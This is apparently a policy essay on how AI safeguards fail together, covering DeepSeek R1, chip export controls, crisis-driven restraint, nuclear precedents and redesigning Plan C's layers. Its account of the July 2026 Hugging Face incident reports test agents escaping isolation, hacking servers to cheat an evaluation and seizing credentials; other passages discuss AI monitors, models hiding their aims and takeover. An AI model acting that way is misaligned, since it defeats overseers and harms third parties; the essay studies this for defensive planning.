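OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models, and it hid o1's full reasoning partly to prevent copying. In late January the company said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately included them. Neither company published enough data for outsiders to settle the matter. R1 had attracted attention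 by showing all of its reasoning, and this competition pushed OpenAI to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning on 6 February, soon after it had complained about copying.

Better protection might not have kept the ability exclusive for long, because DeepSeek's method of rewarding correct answers doesn't require a rival's outputs. OpenAI's limits on o1 mattered less once R1's weights were public. Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and acknowledge that further training could undo its protections.

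Government support for safety rules declined the most visibly. On 20 January Trump revoked a Biden order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

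### How much of this was the change of government?

Trump took office the day DeepSeek released R1, so comparing policy before and after that date mixes the effects of the two events. But several of the changes were already planned. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. France had named the Paris meeting an "action" summit and widened its agenda beyond safety in 2024. Britain had published a plan centered on AI and economic growth a week before R1 came out. R1 therefore can't have started the move away from safety rules, though it probably gave supporters of that move a better argument.

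Altman's promise to speed up releases, by contrast, was a direct response to DeepSeek. So was OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning, though the company might have made that change eventually. R1 also clearly caused the fall in Nvidia's shares. The effects easiest to trace to R1 were in companies and markets, where people could act within days.

A later Chinese success provides a rough check on DeepSeek's effect, because it did not coincide with a change of president. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, reached the top of a widely followed coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that the United States should not slow down AI with excessive regulation. But two months later Trump and Xi agreed to set up their AI incident channel, and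 by November Trump was promising joint guardrails. Kimi K3 gave officials a reason to oppose rules but did not stop them from cooperating. The comparison is imperfect because that summer's hacking incidents were pushing governments toward safeguards.

### What became of export controls and the gap?

Washington has tightened and loosened its chip export controls several times since R1. In April 2025 it halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May 2025 it also withdrew a Biden rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Washington began considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal.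 The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia had lobbied for the change, arguing that a ban could help its Chinese competitors.

China's own import policy came to restrict H200 sales to China more than American export controls did. Few of the chips reached the mainland at first, partly because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent in August. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipments without explaining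 why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three unnamed people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In late 2026, Washington did tighten the rules on data centers in Asia outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases as a result.

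The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed for a time. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. But according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, American government testers put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind in May and thought the gap was widening. The same article says an independent index showed the gap holding fairly steady. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap could now grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

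These developments contradict the most alarmed readings of January 2025. The American lead hadn't disappeared, and cheaper training hadn't made chips less valuable, since Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company by January 2026. The evidence on export controls is mixed. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that restricting computing power slows Chinese companies, as Amodei expected. But DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which supports the critics who expected China to adapt.

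Suspicions about copying gained official support on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation. The agencies' statement shows that the threat of copying from American models' outputs outlasted the original dispute, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied o1 to make R1. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, so the industry didn't follow OpenAI's openness of February 2025.

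### Was it a common-mode failure?

The DeepSeek shock strained several safeguards at once, but it was not a full common-mode failure because no safeguard disappeared as a result. Within about two weeks, R1 weakened belief in the American lead, and the fear of losing that lead put pressure on release schedules and on OpenAI's secrecy about its models' reasoning. Those safeguards all depended on the lead, as the earlier analysis would predict. The evidence that companies cut back on safety work is weak.

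Export controls held partly because they don't depend on a comfortable lead. Amodei and Lutnick saw a shorter lead as a reason to tighten them. This resembles the worked example in which a shock strengthens one layer. The safety frameworks held because companies had publicly promised them by a fixed date, and a few weeks of alarm left little time to back out.

The decline in government interest in safety rules doesn't count as damage from R1, but it still mattered for safety. R1 was released on the day the United States abolished its reporting duty, and the timing would have been the same if the model had been dangerous. Safeguards that fail together by coincidence leave the public as exposed as safeguards that fail from a shared cause.

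R1 was also a mild test because it roughly matched an existing model. Amodei could call the threat overstated because the American companies were still ahead. If a Chinese model had clearly overtaken theirs, he could not have made that argument, and companies would probably have faced much more pressure to release their next models early.

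## Does the crisis that creates the will to restrain AI destroy the ability to do it?

The DeepSeek shock made some companies and governments less willing to restrain AI development, but a different shock, such as an AI system causing serious harm, could make them much more willing. Restraint also requires legislatures that can pass laws, inspectors who can visit data centers, officials who can reach their counterparts abroad, and engineers who understand the systems. A crisis frightening enough to persuade everyone to accept restraint might leave too few of these people and institutions able to do their work.

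P(restraint) = P(will) × P(ability, given the will)

The following numbers are invented. In a quiet year, the chance of enough will to restrain AI is 10 percent and the chance of enough ability is 80 percent, so the chance of restraint, which requires both, is 8 percent. After a contained incident, the figures are 40 and 75 percent, which gives 30 percent. After a catastrophe, they are 90 and 10 percent, which gives 9 percent. Enough will is nine times as likely after the catastrophe as in the quiet year, but restraint is barely more likely.

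### Which crises do the most damage?

The table sorts five kinds of crisis by their probable effects. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Crisis | Will to restrain AI | Ability to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Contained AI incident | Rises, but may soon fade | Almost unharmed |
| Attack on infrastructure | Rises sharply if people blame AI | Weaker while power and communications are down |
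| Economic crash | Falls, unless people blame AI | Weaker after budget cuts, though AI also slows |
| War between great powers | Falls, because each side fears losing | Talks and inspections stop |
| Loss of control over an AI | Rises as far as it can | Possibly gone |

If hackers used AI to cut off power to several cities, voters would demand action, but officials would be busy restoring electricity and finding out who was responsible. If officials blamed a foreign government, they might want more AI for defense. The attack could therefore lead to restraint or to a faster AI race.

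An economic crash usually makes governments reluctant to burden an industry that promises growth. But after the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act because voters blamed the banks. A crash that began with AI companies might lead to similar rules for AI. Such a crash would also leave less money for data centers, which would slow AI, and perhaps less for safety teams.

War is worse for joint restraint because the two governments would probably stop talking when they most needed to, as in a blockade of Taiwan. In a loss of control, everyone might agree that the AI had to be stopped, but it might already control the systems people needed to stop it.

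### What happened in July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best recent example of a contained incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents, many copies of the models working on separate tasks, were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They got around both restrictions and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

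The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept hacking because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

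OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realize what this meant. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

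Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before, and said so publicly on 21 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. This is a small example of how a loss of control could damage the ability to respond, though OpenAI still had enough control to stop the tests.

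OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the signs in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

### What did the attack change?

Companies acted before governments did. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to both the attack and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking, so the attack alone doesn't explain it.

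In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

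The employees who signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* didn't mention the attack in their main statement, but they wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow progress across the frontier. If they are right, much of the ability to restrain AI did not exist when the attack happened, so the attack could not have destroyed it.

In Congress, the first bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman declined to appear, and senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From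 Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The day before the hearing, President Trump and six companies had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 2 June, before the attack, Trump had already ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before their release (PPC Land 2026, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

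The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and should have announced how it will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for these controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor that found serious problems would be reporting on its own client.

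| Response | What changed | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Training stopped twice and resumed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Now required when its strongest models use tools in training or tests | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody, though the White House can apply pressure |
| Bills in Congress | Members proposed a shutdown power and security standards | The government, if the bills become law |
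| Lawsuit in California | An advocacy group asked a court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission | The court, if the group wins |

### Did the midterm elections remove the obstacle?

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its committees will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies.

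The size of the Democratic victory doesn't show how much voters wanted AI rules. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But the poll combined the two issues, and someone angry about a nearby data center may not care about superintelligence. *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (St. George, 2026) reports that voters cited prices, the Iran conflict and corruption. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

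A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump told The New York Times, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", though he also said he was open to good ideas (Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026)).

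Public support is less of a problem. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks Congress could still pass measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to better protect their model weights. It could also add AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto. But he doubts that these steps would slow the race enough.

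Congress also has to organize itself. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. More promisingly, over two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, which could shorten the delay after the next incident.

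### Why did Cuba and Chernobyl lead to safeguards so quickly?

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. They signed the partial nuclear test ban in early August, and the hotline opened at the end of that month.

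The crisis gave leaders a strong reason to finish work that diplomats had already begun. Earlier in 1962, both governments had proposed faster communication between heads of government in rival drafts of a disarmament treaty. Test ban talks had gone on intermittently since 1958, and in August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had put forward a draft ban that left out underground tests. A standing negotiating committee already existed in Geneva. Public fear of radioactive fallout had also been building since the 1950s, so the crisis was not the only reason for the test ban treaty.

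The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. By 26 September, the IAEA's member states had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders and the other on emergency assistance. The notification convention came into force a month later.

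Experts had negotiated both texts in about four weeks that summer, using guidelines the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. One set covered which events countries should report. The US–China channel for AI incidents still has no definition of a reportable event, so officials would have to settle on one during or after an emergency.

Neither Chernobyl nor the Cuban missile crisis destroyed the institutions needed to negotiate restraint. Chernobyl badly damaged the surrounding region, but the IAEA and foreign ministries kept working. If the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, the survivors would have wanted restraint far more, but there might have been no governments able to negotiate it.

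The new safeguards were also fairly modest, mostly improving communication or banning what was easy to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing nuclear weapons underground, and humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis encouraged Soviet leaders to build more missiles. After Chernobyl, the plant's other reactors went back into service, and the last one ran until 2000. IAEA members didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants themselves until 1994.

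### Do warning shots change much?

A warning shot is an alarming but survivable incident that alerts the public and governments to a danger. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares argued from the COVID pandemic that such incidents would do little to produce sensible AI policy. Millions of people had died, yet governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Stopping this research should have been easy, since only a few researchers wanted it and governments often funded it. AI, by contrast, has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

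Soares considered the reply that sensible advisers were too junior in 2020 and would have more influence by the time of an AI crisis. He partly sympathized, but doubted that advisers have much effect. He concluded that anyone who counts on governments to respond to a warning shot must explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective next time.

One of Soares's readers objected that governments had acted to fix the Y2K computer bug, track asteroids and secure former Soviet nuclear weapons, sometimes before any disaster. Governments may respond better when the harm has a clear date, the decision-makers are personally at risk and good options already exist. A reader who defended Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so matching the best past responses wouldn't be enough.

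Since then, governments have done some of what Soares thought COVID should have led to. In May 2025, Trump ordered a halt to some federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. This weakens the claim that warning shots achieve almost nothing. But these steps took more than five years, and if the shorter forecasts of AI progress are right, a response that slow would come too late.

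Another of Soares's readers suggested that AI companies might slow down even if policy didn't change. OpenAI's pauses support this, but they were short, and OpenAI decided when to end them.

People also interpret an incident according to what they already believe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the release of ChatGPT was a warning shot mainly for people who had already worked out what such a system would mean. The Senate hearing fits this account, because senators who heard about the same attack still disagreed about China. An incident can also increase the pressure to race by convincing a government that AI is a powerful weapon. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats this uncertainty as a reason to decide in advance how to respond, which can counteract panic.

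Wiblin argues for drafting laws in advance, without assuming that governments will respond well on their own. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about AI risk, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto would take another event at least as shocking. After such an event, willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater within days, and nobody would have time to write careful legislation.

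He also expects the debate to change. Lawmakers now try to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference. More of the legislators involved would know little about AI, and politicians would need a simple message, which he thinks might be "ban superintelligence". A good draft would therefore have to get through a debate among people who hadn't read it.

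There is some evidence that lawmakers use existing drafts in a crisis. In November 2026, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased pressure for tighter chip export controls. Lawmakers soon circulated revised language from four existing bills to add to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. But lawmakers also use bad drafts. Congress passed the Patriot Act with little debate about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years.

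### When does will arrive in time?

Support has to last long enough for governments to make a decision, and the resulting safeguard has to be ready before the danger arrives:

Time to decide ≤ time that support lasts

Time to decide + time to build ≤ time until dangerous AI

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong support for restraining AI lasts six months after a crisis and dangerous AI arrives after 18 months. Suppose also that governments want an agreement that depends on monitoring equipment.

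| Situation when the crisis comes | Time to decide | Time to build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 9 months | 15 months | Support fades before a decision |
| Equipment ready, no draft agreement | 9 months | 3 months | Support fades before a decision |
| Draft ready, no equipment | 4 months | 15 months | Dangerous AI arrives a month too soon |
| Both ready | 4 months | 3 months | Works after 7 months |
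| Both ready, but the crisis doubles every delay | 8 months | 6 months | Support fades before a decision |

Preparation helps only if the crisis leaves the institutions working reasonably well. In the last row, the draft and the equipment both exist, but officials can't reach a decision before people stop wanting one.

Public alarm may not be enough, because the people who can block a measure also have to change their minds. In the United States, that currently means the president, or enough of his party in Congress to override his veto. An international agreement needs a similar change in Beijing. After Chernobyl, governments could adopt a rule on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union had its own reasons to accept. An AI incident that frightened only Americans would give China less reason to accept inspections.

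People must also agree on roughly what happened. OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face attack gave Congress something definite to respond to within two days. If OpenAI had kept quiet, lawmakers might have treated it as an ordinary hack. Companies that expect harsh new laws after an incident have a reason to disclose less, so strong public demand for such laws could make the next warning harder to detect.

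Governments also have less time to respond to AI than they had with nuclear power. Chernobyl's remaining reactors were no more dangerous in September 1986 than they had been in April, so negotiators could take five months without the danger growing. AI keeps improving while governments decide. More than five months will have passed between the Hugging Face attack and the Accord's first deadline, and OpenAI released the more capable Astra during that time.

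## How can a plan be built so that its layers fail separately?

Planners can look for the conditions that several safeguards share, then rebuild the safeguards one at a time until at least one would survive each likely shock. Replacing one exposed layer removed about three-quarters of the joint risk in the earlier example, so planners don't have to make every layer independent. Nuclear engineers have rules for doing this, but each rule requires spending more money, moving more slowly or giving up some secrecy.

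### How to check a plan

1. List the safeguards, and write down everything each one needs in order to work.
2. List the shocks that could strike while the plan is running, including those an opponent could cause.
3. Mark whether each safeguard would hold, weaken or fail under each shock.
4. Find the shocks that no safeguard survives, and the conditions that several safeguards share.
5. Change one safeguard so that it no longer needs a shared condition, and write down what the change costs.
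6. Start again, because the changed safeguard has new needs.

The list of needs has to include everything each safeguard requires to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. At Fukushima Daiichi, a list that stopped at the two air-cooled generators would have shown that they needed no seawater but omitted their switchgear in the basement. For an outside evaluator, the list would include legal access, staff, computing power, permission to publish, and an official who has to act on the findings.

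A planner can often find a condition that several safeguards share without knowing which shock will affect it. Moving some of Fukushima's switchgear uphill, for example, would have made sense as protection against either a tsunami or a burst pipe. Records of past failures also help, especially when organizations pool them across borders. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort by nuclear safety bodies.

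People who run a safeguard tend to overrate it, so someone else should test it. American nuclear plants hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. The guards know when the test is happening, which makes it less realistic, but the exercises have exposed real weaknesses. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) recommends that independent teams design such exercises. For an AI plan, the equivalent would be a war game that hits every safeguard with the same shock at once.

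### The engineers' rules

Software can also have the diversity that the NRC wants in pumps. One computer might shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high and another when the temperature does, so a mistake in the pressure program leaves the temperature program working. *EN 62340:2010*, a European standard for nuclear control systems, combines this kind of diversity with physical separation and with independence between backup channels, so that a fault in one can't spread. Under the standard, designers should also avoid relying on outside dates and messages. If four computers take the date from one clock, an impossible date could stop them all.

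The World Nuclear Association counts electrical isolation, functional independence and independent communication as forms of separation, along with distance. It reports that regulators often define such terms vaguely or inconsistently.

Some nuclear plants add a backup with a different design in case every channel of the main protection system fails in the same way. The IAEA says that countries set different criteria for these backups and have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate, so AI planners have no accepted standard to copy.

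### What would these rules mean for AI?

Inspection should keep working after two governments stop trusting each other. Devices installed in advance would do this better than visits, which can stop as easily as New START's did. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, mentions AI monitors that would protect commercial secrets by reporting only whether a site is complying. It also mentions recomputing part of a training run to check what the developer declared. Shih and colleagues stress that governments first have to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. A government could still unplug the devices, but it couldn't blame the loss of data on travel problems. Engineers would have to finish the devices before relations broke down, and the devices would cover only the data centers that inspectors knew about.

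AI overseers should come from models that miss different errors, and at least one check should use no AI at all. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building works equally well however capable the model is, as long as the model has no other way out. The plan could also require two people to approve any change to the monitoring system, as the United States requires two people to be present when anyone handles nuclear weapons. These checks might stop a theft, but they can't detect a model quietly doing bad research.

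For outside evaluators, separation means the company they examine can't end their access or pay. A law could give them a right of entry and fund them through a compulsory levy on developers. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through mandatory fees on nuclear plant operators. Wiblin wants Congress to adequately fund CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. He also sees signs of broad support for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, which would give officials information that doesn't depend on an evaluator's contract. But a government that lost interest in safety could cut the funding, which is a reason to keep some evaluators privately funded.

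An incident channel needs its own short agreement and its own staff, separate from talks about trade or arms sales. Otherwise either government can suspend it to protest something else. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The drawback is that duty officers on a purely technical channel can pass on a warning but can't promise much in return.

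Software patches, disease surveillance and screening of orders for synthetic DNA help no matter which company or country is ahead. OscarD notes that screening DNA orders does nothing about natural outbreaks, while watching only for diseases that jump from animals misses deliberate outbreaks, so a country needs both. These public defenses would do much more against human criminals and weaker AIs than against a superintelligence. The leader could also give rivals an alignment method, which the roadmap expects them to use if it takes few extra resources, but publishing the method may help them catch up.

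Finally, governments can agree on a measure before a crisis and have it take effect automatically when the crisis comes. Fukushima's running reactors shut down when the ground shook, without anyone having to decide. A law could likewise make any developer whose AI breaks into outside systems stop training its strongest models for 60 days, unless a regulator ends the pause early. Automatic measures can also do the wrong thing, as Unit 1's fail-safe valves did. A triggered pause might stop the most careful developer just after a careless rival had stolen its model. The regulator's power to end the pause would help in that case, but companies could also lobby the regulator to end pauses that should continue.

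### Redesigning Plan C one safeguard at a time

The roadmap is a more detailed version of Greenblatt's Plan C. It assumes a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months, instead of his original 2 to 9. The company prepares until AI makes its research labor about three times as fast, then uses AI for safety work while guarding against that AI. Once its AI can take over both AI development and safety work, the company stops making it more capable. It spends most of the remaining lead checking and improving the AI's trustworthiness, then hands over management to the AI. It saves a little of the lead so that the AIs don't have to rush afterward.

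Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim that this is safe. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan recommends.

The marks in the next two tables are judgments.

| Plan C's safeguard | A rival catches up | A state steals the weights | The AI hides its aims | Capabilities jump | Managers lose patience |
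|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the handover | Fails | Fails | Weakens | Weakens | Fails |
| Protection of the weights | Weakens | Fails | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| AI monitors | Weakens | Holds | Fails | Fails | Weakens |
| Tests of the AI's trustworthiness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Weakens | Fails |

The pause and the tests fail under the same three shocks, because most of the testing happens during the pause. Only one entry in the table is marked "holds".

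A law requiring every leading American developer to pause together would protect the pause from impatient managers and American competition, but not from a Chinese rival. The roadmap and AI 2040's version of Plan C both allow for something similar. The law would delay every developer it covered, including those with less dangerous models, and the president might veto it.

Outside evaluators with legal access could publish a bad test result even if managers wanted to continue. They would have to be in place early, because METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than a two-month lead. A company with a standing team of evaluators would give up some secrecy and its control over bad news.

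Under Redwood Research's plan for the imaginary company Magma, most safety resources would go to preparation before AI speeds up research more than threefold, and extreme security for the model's weights would be one of the main priorities. Security finished before the pause doesn't compete with testing during it, but the work slows the company earlier, while it is still trying to build its lead. Defenders also have to stop intruders from altering the model. If a hostile state planted a hidden loyalty in the AI, the company could hand its most important decisions to an AI that serves that state.

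Weak security changes the best time to slow down. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models, the leading American company would lose very little ground by slowing down early, because China would slow down too. The roadmap suggests that American companies in that position might match the pace China would set on its own.

Fixed limits on data and human approval of risky actions would still restrain an AI that fooled the AI monitors. They would also slow the AI's useful work, and a 20 percent slowdown would reduce the safety research done in a five-month pause to four months' worth.

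**Public defenses** would be a new layer, which governments and other companies would have to help pay for. They could block some routes that a criminal or an escaped AI might use, but they couldn't make the handover safe.

| Redesigned safeguard | A rival catches up | A state steals the weights | The AI hides its aims | Capabilities jump | Managers lose patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | Weakens | Fails | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
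| Security finished early | Holds | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
| AI monitors and fixed limits | Weakens | Holds | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Tests by a standing outside team | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |
| Public defenses | Holds | Holds | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |

The redesign greatly improves three of the five columns. It helps less in the other two, where the AI hides its aims or its capabilities jump, and no layer fully holds against either.

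It also makes the legal pause and the evaluators' access both depend on Washington, so a new president or Congress could remove them together. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office. On a second pass through the six steps, the planner might give the evaluators a separate right of access under state law. Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap until Congress does. A state right would protect the evaluators' access from a change of president, but Congress could still override it.

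For the two stubborn columns, Greenblatt and Larsen consider ways to avoid the handover. In one, which they call self-immolation, the company stops improving its AI, lets rivals overtake it, and puts everything into safety work that it gives away. This needs no lead, so a rival's advance can't defeat it. But rivals may ignore the work, and Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders are very unlikely to agree. They also consider copying human minds into software, so that the people managing AI development could work at AI speed. They guess this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous effort, and call it almost hopeless under Plan C.

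### Can extra safeguards make a plan less safe?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire.

Every added component is another thing that can cause a disaster. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains this with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if the other one stops, but any engine can catch fire and bring down the plane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each engine has a 1 percent chance of stopping and a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal fire. The chance of disaster is 1.1 percent with one engine and about 0.21 percent with two, but it rises to 0.30 percent with three and 0.40 percent with four. Similarly, each extra evaluator with a copy of a model is one more place it could be stolen from.

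Sagan's other two arguments are that guards may relax because they expect their colleagues to be alert, which he calls social shirking, and that organizations may take more risks because they feel protected. Don Norman, a design specialist, gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. He adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors and writing down passwords. An AI researcher with a few weeks to beat a rival would have a strong reason to do the same.

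Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. As managers hired more guards, security rose but then fell before it reached the target, because infiltrators got in faster than managers could screen for them. Social shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. Overconfidence alone didn't cause this reversal, but it left the site more vulnerable to an infiltrator.

Bunn replied that Sagan had offered a warning, not a case against hiring. He also showed how much depends on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed fraction. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that, apart from shirking, the guards succeed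 or fail independently.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody had public data to show which column was right. Bunn also pointed out advantages of larger forces. One traitor could be fatal to a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not to a force of 20. Guards who think they can win are also less likely to run away.

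The dispute affects how planners should add AI safeguards. Bunn cited evidence that some plants had expanded security after 2001 by overworking guards and hurrying background checks, and AI companies that suddenly need hundreds of evaluators could make the same mistakes. The White House Accord could give each company three sets of reviewers, and each set might assume that the others have already checked. A company could test for this by planting faults for reviewers to catch, telling some that they are the only check and others that two more will follow. If the second group catches fewer, reviewers are shirking, and the company can measure by how much.

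### When is one strong safeguard better?

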